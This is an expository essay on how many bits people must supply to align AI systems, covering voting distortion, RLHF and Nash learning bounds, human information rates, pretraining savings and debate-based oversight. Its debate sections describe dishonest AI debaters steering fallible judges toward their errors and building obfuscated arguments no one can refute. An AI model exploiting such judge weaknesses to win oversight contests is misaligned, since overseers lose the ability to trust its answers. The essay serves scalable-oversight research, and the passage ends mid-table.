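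Suppose each of m candidates has some value to every voter, and each voter's values add up to 1. A complete ranking of 1,000 candidates takes about 8,530 bits per voter, but it doesn't reveal how strongly the voter feels. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) reports that rules based on rankings have a worst-case distortion on the order of m² if they choose the winner deterministically, and at least on the order of √m if they may use a lottery. For 1,000 candidates, these are about a million and 32, before constant factors.

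Voters can do better with fewer bits if they report how strong their preferences are. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that Mandal and colleagues proved that, with m candidates, reaching a distortion of d takes on the order of m/d bits per voter, or m/d³ if the system may choose its questions at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 candidates and a distortion of 5, that is 200 bits or 8 bits. If the omitted factors are small, a few hundred well-chosen bits can give a much stronger guarantee than a ranking that takes thousands.

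Rankings are more useful in metric voting, where voters and candidates have positions in a space and voters want a candidate close to them. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) contrasts this setting with Mandal and colleagues' model, where values need not have this structure. If two voters are close to the same candidate, they can't be very far from each other, so a voter's choice gives some information about how that voter sees the other candidates. Many natural voting rules then keep the distortion below a fixed number, however many candidates there are.

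Even so, a deterministic rule needs answers from a large share of voters. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that with n voters, keeping distortion to at most α takes at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total, for any α of 3 or more. For a million voters and a distortion of at most 3, the minimum is 500,000 bits. This is because the voters who stay silent might all strongly prefer the losing candidate, while those who spoke for the winner might be nearly indifferent. Polling a random sample of voters could take fewer bits, but with a small chance of a bad result.

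### What comparisons leave out

Developers who train language models on comparisons face a similar problem, because different users want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assumed that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores and compares one pair of responses. They proved that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

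(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with infinitely many users. If β is 5, the limit is about 2.5, so users may get only 40% of the average value that the best response would give them.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of users give one response a score of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give that response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always choose their favourite, while the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the favourite wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, so the data can't identify the favourite, even though its average score is 2.5 times that of any other response.

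The problem is the use of comparisons, not a shortage of bits. If each user instead saw a single response and said "yes" with a probability equal to their score for it, the share of users who said "yes" would approach the response's average score. One bit per user would then eventually be enough to find the best response. In a comparison, though, the chance of choosing a response levels off as the preference for it gets stronger, so a user who cares a hundred times as much is far less than a hundred times as likely to change the result.

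Asking each user for two comparisons could help in principle. In the example, a user who chooses the minority's favourite in one comparison has about a 51% chance, rather than 50%, of choosing it in another, and with enough users a method could detect that difference. But Gölz and colleagues show that however many comparisons each user makes, the same lower bound applies to any method, including the standard ones, that rarely selects a response which loses to every other response by majority vote.

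Those methods differ in how close they come to the limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and then maximises it. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time, and its distortion exactly matches the lower bound.

| β | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper limit for reinforcement learning from human feedback, if the model may change freely |
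|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under this restriction, relative to the best model the restriction allows. Under the same restriction, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β, and may have no limit if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. The fitted reward can be accurate for responses that people compare often but badly wrong for the rarely compared ones that the restriction still allows.

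All these methods give every user the same mix of responses. A system that has information about its users can give them different responses. If half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B, any single mix has an average value of 1/2, while giving each user their favourite has an average value of 1.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that meets Gölz and colleagues' limit separately for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, and still needs only one comparison per user. The total number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons as it would if the group made up 10%.

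Brodkey and colleagues proved that the original limit still applies when a person's group reveals nothing about what that person wants. But when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the system is free to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under Brodkey and colleagues' method.

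## How many bits can people supply, and how many does pretraining save?

Dividing a minimum number of bits by the rate at which people can supply them gives a minimum time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put this rate at about 10 bits per second for a wide range of human activities. They count only differences between actions that matter to the task. They ignore how hard a typist strikes the keys, for example, because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she supplies about 10 bits per second.

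People also take in information slowly when they only have to memorise it, so slow fingers don't explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible positions, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 17.7.

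Speech seems to be faster than typing. Coupé and colleagues measured about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The rate hardly varies because faster languages pack fewer bits into each syllable, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, gives an average of about six syllables a second, which makes 6.5 bits per syllable. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares the 39 bits per second, which is a measure of sounds, with Bergey and DeDeo's estimate of about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 for a narrator speaking 160 words a minute, using the same method as for typing. A listener who knows the language can predict many of the sounds, so 13 is probably the better guide to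 how much information a speaker adds. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models how people work with AI agents, assumes a ceiling of about 20 bits per second.

Critics mostly dispute what the figure of 10 bits per second covers. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand and walk would give a far higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, which makes brain–computer interfaces, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second. This treats the joints as moving independently and unpredictably, but their movements are correlated and partly predictable.

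The rate may not be fixed either. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people process more information when a tracking task gets harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the mental control that selects what to attend to has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. Telling an AI system what one wants is a deliberate task, so a plausible range is 3 to 39 bits per second. Using a rate from this range instead of 10 would change the times below by a factor of about four at most in either direction.

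### From bits to hours

Suppose Alice must give an AI system a number for each of 1,000 unrelated objectives, to a precision of 1%. Each number has 100 possible values and takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so she needs about 6,600 bits. At 10 bits per second, sending them takes 11 minutes. This calculation uses the part of Nayebi's first lower bound that holds for two agents, M log(1/ε), with the unknown constant set to 1.

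At 10 bits per second, a person with an unrelated yes-or-no view on each of 2^30 states would need about 3.4 years without a break to communicate all of those views. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description of a state doubles the number of states, and therefore the time.

| What Alice must convey | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second | Time at 39 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2^20 goals on a shared list | 20 | 2 seconds | half a second |
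| 1,000 unrelated numbers, each to 1% | 6,600 | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One bit for each of 2^20 states | 1 million | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| One bit for each of 2^30 states | 1.1 billion | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| One bit for each of 2^40 states | 1.1 trillion | 3,500 years | 890 years |

A thousand people with the same views could split the work for 2^30 states and finish in 30 hours, but ten more facts would bring each person's time back to 3.4 years.

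The 11-minute estimate is optimistic. The measured rates come mostly from practised people doing tasks with a clear right answer. Communication bounds also exclude thinking time, and Alice may have to think for an hour before she knows how much privacy she would give up for convenience.

People may also not have enough unrelated views to need the longest times in the table. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at the limit they estimate, day and night for 100 years, would take in about 30 billion bits. The genome adds at most 6 billion. If a person's values come from these two sources, they fit into 36 billion bits, while unrelated views on 2^40 states would take 30 times as much. Alice's views on so many states would have to follow from something shorter, even if she couldn't say what it was.

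This ceiling may be too low because it leaves out chance differences in how brains develop. Zheng and Meister also concede that unconscious learning could in principle get round it, though they know of no convincing account of how. The storage capacity of the brain's synapses sets a much looser ceiling, which they estimate at 5 × 10^14 bits at most. That is enough for unrelated views on only 2^48 states.

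### Would a brain–computer interface help?

Nayebi argues that connecting brains directly to AI systems, as Elon Musk has proposed, would run into the same barrier. He is right about the number of bits, because the bounds apply however the bits travel, but a faster channel would reduce the time needed to send them. At 10,000 bits per second, the 3.4 years for 2^30 states would shrink to 30 hours. If the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact, though, a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more facts in the same time.

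An interface also probably could not be that fast. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could already handle. They think people's inner lives feel richer than this because people could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake that for having them all at once.

Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, noting that the existing measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The speed of any such stream is an open empirical question.

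The brain-computer interfaces with published rates are slower than ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister cite an implant from 2021 that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their typist. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for pointing with Brainfingers, against roughly 5 to 6 for a mouse. These devices can help people who can't speak or move, but they don't yet give anyone else a faster way to explain their values.

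Recording more brain activity wouldn't necessarily help with that. Jiang distinguishes the signals a device can record, the mental states a computer can decode from them, and what the person is willing to confirm as their own expression. A device might pick up a word that Alice considered and rejected, or a flash of anger that she would disown. A system could learn about her from these, but someone would still have to decide which of her reactions reflect what she values, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about temptation. If Alice has to decide, her slow rate of deliberate choice limits the process again.

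Prediction is a better way to save Alice's time. Jiang notes that a decoder that anticipates a user's words needs fewer explicit selections from the user. Similarly, if an AI system can guess most of what Alice would say, she only has to correct its mistakes.

### How much does current training ask of people?

Developers often collect human judgments far more slowly than 10 bits per second. A rater's choice between two responses carries at most one bit. If each response is 300 words long, the rater must read about 3,000 characters, which takes between one and two minutes at the 28 to 45 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for reading. The rater therefore supplies about a hundredth of a bit per second, a thousandth of the typist's rate.

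A set of 100,000 such comparisons carries at most 100,000 bits and takes at least 1,850 hours to read. If the answers are as noisy as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where each carries at most 0.044 bits, the whole set carries at most 4,400 bits.

Written principles are denser. At one bit per character, a 20,000-word document on how a model should behave holds about 100,000 bits, and a fast typist could copy it in under three hours. Many of those bits encode choices of wording that make no difference to what the model should do. But a phrase such as "respect people's privacy" can settle thousands of cases for a reader who already knows what people mean by privacy.

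Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. If a model passes once in every 100 attempts, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average. An automatic grader can produce millions of results without taking up anyone's time, but those results can't provide more information about what the designer wants than the designer put into the grader. If the grader is a 50,000-bit program, a billion graded attempts provide at most 50,000 bits about the designer's wishes.

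### What a pretrained model already knows

In the earlier examples, Alice could name one of 2^20 goals in 20 bits because Bob had the same list. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of mostly human text, might give an AI system something like that list. The number of bits the system would still need to identify someone's goal is the conditional description length of that goal, given what the model has learned.

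Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define and measure a version of this for tasks. The hypothesis in their title is that models learn nearly everything in pretraining, and that later training mainly brings it out. In their definition, a task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity, C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. Its conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that does this with access to a model whose weights are θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference,

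C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

This saving can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model by more than a constant, because a program could always include the whole model.

No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked. Some contained training examples compressed with the model itself. Others contained a small set of extra weights or a compressed prompt. The researchers counted the bits in each program's script and data, but left out standard software libraries. They tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on school maths problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions in ways a computer can check. Before adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the maths problems.

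| Pretrained model and task | Score reached | Length of program, in bits | Time to supply it at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 72.2% | 4,358 | 7 minutes |
| Olmo3-32B, maths | 78.4% | about 1.2 million | 33 hours |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | 34.4, up from 22.6, on a standard quality score | 3,992 | 7 minutes |
| Olmo3-7B, instructions | 68.5% | 25 million | 29 days |
| SmolLM3-3B, maths | 58.4% | 50 billion | 160 years |

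These lengths are upper limits, and shorter programs may exist. The short lengths are more informative because they prove that a few thousand bits can be enough. The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 may only mean that nobody has found a better method.

Pretraining made the short programs possible. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach a maths score of at most 1.1% when Olmo3-7B had random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. They also tested models that had gone through their developers' later training, and found that programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. But that later training included the training data for both the maths and the instruction tasks, so the developers may have already supplied some of the bits that appear to be saved.

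These results make it plausible that a pretrained model would need few bits to act on widely shared values, but the experiments don't measure this. Each task came with an agreed scoring rule, and the researchers could keep whichever programs scored well. With values, the scoring rule is what people are trying to convey.

A program's length also doesn't measure how much searching it took to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found their programs by trying many settings and checking the scores, but they count only the length of the final program. Similarly, a 20-bit password is short, but a stranger would need about half a million guesses on average to find it.

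Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most. A model that reaches 72.2% still gets more than a quarter of the problems wrong, and violating a value only in rare emergencies would barely lower its average. A model can also know what people value without acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a goal and its opposite take programs of about the same length, so a low conditional description length doesn't show that training will arrive at the right one.

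### Does it matter where the bits come from?

In an online discussion of Nayebi's results, a commenter suggested that needing many bits is less of a problem if most of alignment happens during pretraining. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, yet a system with the right pointer could deduce almost all of them from the training text, so people would only have to supply the pointer. Nayebi replied that the lower bound still applies, whichever stage the bits are supplied in, because a pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses and building that index during pretraining means resolving the same ambiguity. The commenter agreed that this was obvious, but answered that 30 trillion tokens hold about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

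The figure of 10^15 bits is roughly the size of the text as uncompressed files. If a token averages four characters and each character carries one bit of information, the text holds closer to 10^14 bits. A typist supplying 10 bits per second would need about 380,000 years to produce that much, but people had already written most of the text for other reasons.

Nayebi counts all the bits the system receives, while the commenter counts only the bits people still have to supply. Suppose people could have any of 2^20 sets of values, all equally likely to a system that knows nothing. If human text rules out all but 32 of them, people have to supply only 5 more bits. The system has still received 20 bits in total, as Nayebi's reply requires, but 15 of them came from text people had already written. A developer who has to pay raters needs to know how many bits the raters must supply, and the commenter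 is right about that number.

The lower bounds are consistent with this because they are worst cases over the agents' starting beliefs, so they set no minimum for a system that starts with a good idea of what people want. The factor of M also assumes that the objectives are unrelated, but one passage of text can be evidence about honesty, kindness and privacy at once.

Nayebi's reply is stronger when views really are unrelated. Even if all 10^14 bits were about values, the text could settle separate yes-or-no views on only about 2^46 states. That many states can be described with 46 yes-or-no facts, just 16 more than in the 3.4-year example. The number of views doubles with each added fact, so pretraining can't keep up, though by Zheng and Meister's estimates no single person's values could consist of that many unrelated views.

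How much pretraining saves in practice depends on whether the training text bears on the question. The text contains a lot about what people in general think of theft, but very little about how Alice would weigh her privacy against her convenience, and nothing direct about choices nobody has faced. Where two readings of her wishes fit the text equally well, as in the earlier example of work e-mail addresses, someone has to ask her. The commenter's argument depends on few such questions remaining after pretraining, but nobody has measured how many do.

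## Can people oversee more than they can read?

Even if pretraining leaves people with little to explain, someone still has to check what an AI system does, and the system may produce far more work than anyone can read. Debate is a method in which untrusted AI systems do most of the checking on each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

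Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16, and Carol is the judge. The answer is six, but Alice claims seven. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven, so at least one count is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must divide that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob picks |
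|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Carol now only has to decide whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. If Alice had given the right counts throughout, Bob could not have led Carol to any number that proved Alice wrong. A debate about the first 2^20 numbers takes 20 halvings, and Carol reads fewer than a thousand bits.

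Irving and colleagues proved that a debate lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE with work that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. A judge who checks one system's answer and explanation can settle only problems in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Carol, the judge, gets one step in a thousand wrong. In a computation with a million steps, she is wrong about roughly a thousand, and a dishonest debater who knows her weaknesses can steer the debate to one of those. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question.

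### How little can the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The bits can come from the question or the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer to a yes-or-no question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then Alice's values for its output and two inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have gone wrong at some gate, so an honest Bob can always find one. The judge therefore needs to read at most

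log₂ s + 3 bits,

which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

Debaters can help with the equality problem, which takes 1,000,001 bits to solve with certainty when two agents each hold a million-bit string. Suppose Alice and Bob can both see both strings, and Bob says the strings differ. He can use 20 bits to name a position where he claims they differ, and Carol can compare the two bits there. She reads 22 bits and never makes a mistake, because the debaters have already compared the strings and she only has to check which of them is right.

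The main theorem is that a judge can settle a problem by reading O(log n) bits of a debate exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of advice that depends only on the input length n. To prove that O(log n) bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's work. If judging an ordinary debate takes n³ gates, Alice can write out that computation and Bob can point to an error in it, so the judge reads only 3 log₂ n + 3 bits. For the converse, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can look at only polynomially many places in the transcript, even counting every value those bits could take. The debaters can therefore leave out the rest of the transcript, and a polynomial-time judge can follow a lookup table.

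If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or 20 for a million-bit input, because a procedure that reads fewer can't reach every position. Letting the judge use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 bits are enough for million-bit inputs however complex the problem is, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this. In the example with n³ gates, the theorem gives 63 bits.

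Proving that a particular problem needs many more bits than the minimum may be very hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound proved so far is about 5n gates.

### When the steps are human judgements

No formula can determine whether a contract clause is fair, so theorists often treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. The interactive proofs that Juba and Sudan used to check a single server require a precise mathematical description of the computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the main theorems about such proofs become false when the computation can consult a black box, but they show that competition between two debaters can still be used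 to check it.

In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step, and the person judges it. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

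People's judgements vary, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. In one example, a system reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings depends on K, which limits how much small changes in people's judgements can change the conclusion, but not on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol still requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, partly because it tests Alice's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point.

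The honest side also has to write out the entire argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be infeasible even when the AI system's own reasoning is short, because the version people can check may be far longer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Alice had to expand only the parts Bob disputed. This works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake.

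Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root, into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob would need information about the factors to know which half to dispute, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. If he guesses at every division, the chance that he is still disputing a range that contains a factor after 20 divisions is less than one in a million, so Carol will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

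Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, but they found the same problem in debates between people. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones may also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

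*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice find the error instead. She divides her claim into q subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. If Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and neither debater knows which contains the factor, Bob can give each a 10% chance. Alice can't improve on his estimates, so she gains very little by challenging them.

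Bob can do this with an amount of computation that depends on Alice's. The limit on his computation includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but more than 10 billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

An honest Alice has a harder task than in ordinary debate, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim, so her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100. When Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer, because it can't distinguish such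 arguments from false ones.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The corrected theorem still guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth. The guarantee separates honest answers from dishonest ones only if Bob keeps Alice's possible gains from his errors below this amount, and meeting that condition multiplies the limit on his work by about 18 trillion.

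*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob doesn't need to know which ones are wrong. He either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

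If the argument has d levels, each run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Each run needs at most one human judgement, while checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. In this example, if every step has a sensitivity of 4, being right 90% of the time takes at least 820 queries by the honest debater and the judge combined. But a debater who can already predict people's judgements can do most of the checking without asking them.

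People may not need a second debater if an answer would stay the same despite enough errors in the human judgements behind it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols that let a single untrusted system prove its answer when the answer would not change even if a fraction ε of those judgements were wrong. If the system has limited computing power, a person needs to check on the order of 1/ε judgements, so on the order of 100 when ε is 1%. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the person would have to check them all.

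### What judges read in practice

Human judges read whole passages, which contain many more bits than the counts in the theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read up to 600 words, or roughly 3,000 bits. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single adviser didn't improve accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so people did only slightly better than chance even after the debate. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, but every judge had to read the debate.

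Replacing people with weaker AI judges would save human time, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

Judges may be able to read less without losing accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Cross-examination also needs only one objection, but its guarantee requires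 the judge to check that objection.

### Checking an answer and conveying a standard

Debate reduces the number of bits a person needs to check an answer against a fixed standard, but not the number needed to convey that standard. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the debaters and the judge all know the function that determines the right answer. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters can consult human judgement as freely as the judge can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this access as knowledge that AI systems gain in training, and acknowledge that this may overestimate what the systems know.

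Suppose Carol receives a contract with 1,024 clauses and would reject exactly one. If Bob knows her views, he can name that clause in ten bits, and she has to read only that one. If he knows nothing about her views, he can only guess, and she will read about half the contract on average before finding it.

Each verdict in a debate carries at most one bit. If Carol has unrelated yes-or-no views on 2^20 kinds of clause and the system knows none of them, she would need at least a million debates to convey them all through verdicts. Nayebi treats debate as a case of agreement, but the part of his first lower bound that holds for two agents concerns numbers that only one of them knows. That part is consistent with a judge reading 23 bits, because the judge only has to learn which debater is right.

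However, debate can save Carol from stating views the debaters can already predict. If both correctly expect her to accept a clause, they have no reason to bring it to her, and she can focus on the clauses they dispute. But if both are wrong, as two systems trained on the same text might be, neither will object and she may never see the clause.

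## Do the bounds rule out aligning an AI with all human values?

Even with debate, people must convey the standard they want AI systems to meet, and Nayebi argues that this is infeasible if the standard is everything they value. The abstract of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* calls encoding "all human values" "inherently intractable". The argument has four steps:

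1. In the worst case, the number of bits that agents must exchange grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M.
2. Human values may require as many objectives as there are states, D.
3. D often grows exponentially with the length of a task's description.
4. Aligning an AI with all human values would therefore take exponentially many bits, so people should choose a smaller set of objectives.

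The first step holds for two agents whose objectives are unrelated, and the third is true of many tasks. But growth in proportion to M is slow. At 6.6 bits each, a million unrelated values take 6.6 million bits, which one person could supply in 23 eight-hour days at 10 bits per second. Including more people wouldn't take longer, because they can all answer at once. If 8 billion people each spent 11 minutes giving 1,000 numbers, their answers would fill 6.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Deciding between people who want different things would be harder.

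The conclusion therefore requires an exponential number of unrelated values. Nayebi states this condition in his discussion, where he writes of an "exponentially large or high-entropy set of human values", but not in the abstract.

### Are there as many values as states?

The agents in Nayebi's framework disagree only about the state, so an AI can be unsure of Alice's values only if the state includes them. Suppose she has unrelated yes-or-no views on 20 questions. That gives 20 objectives but 2^20 possible sets of views, and so at least 2^20 states. In general, M unrelated yes-or-no objectives need at least 2^M states, so M can't be as large as the number of states, D.

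One unrelated objective per state makes sense only if a "state" is a situation that Alice has a view about, and each view reveals nothing about any other. Conveying 2^40 such views at 10 bits per second would take her 3,500 years, but Zheng and Meister's estimates suggest that nobody has that many.

In the online discussion of his results, Nayebi points out that people may agree about some situations and disagree about others, which splits one value into many. The amount of communication needed then depends on how many exceptions there are. If an AI correctly predicts Alice's views on all but 1% of 2^20 situations, she can tell it which ones it has wrong in about 85,000 bits, or 2.4 hours. If it is wrong about only 100 situations, she needs about 1,500 bits, or two and a half minutes. But she would have to find the exceptions first, which could take much longer than reporting them.

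Nayebi's first lower bound is also for the worst case. Its proof uses random, unrelated numbers, which typically require that much communication. Whether human values typically do too depends on how well some values predict others, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### What if the AI defers to people?

The framework requires every agent to update from its own prior until their estimates match. An AI that adopts a person's stated value has an easier task. In the boiler example with the warning light, no conversation could bring Alice's and Bob's probabilities together. But if Bob agrees to use Alice's figure, she can send it to within 1% in seven bits. He would also adopt her mistakes, so deference makes more sense for what Alice values than for how boilers work.

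Alice can often send a choice instead of a value. She needs one bit to accept or reject an action the AI proposes, and about 3.3 bits to choose among ten options. Nayebi's framework can also represent this kind of agreement, because an objective can be whether an action is the best one available.

The AI can save more of Alice's time by asking only when her answer would change what it does. Suppose she gives privacy a weight between 0 and 1, and the AI should choose a slower but more private service if that weight is above 0.3. If the AI already knows the weight is between 0.5 and 0.9, it has no reason to ask. If it knows only that the weight is between 0.2 and 0.6, it can ask whether the weight is above 0.3. Her answer settles the decision and narrows the range for later decisions.

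Now suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions, each with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and Alice's weights are also random. The AI needs to ask only if no earlier threshold for the same value lies between the new threshold and her weight. For the tth decision about a value, this happens with probability 2/(t + 1). The expected number of questions is the sum of these probabilities.

| Unrelated values | Decisions about each value | Questions Alice must answer |
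|---|---|---|
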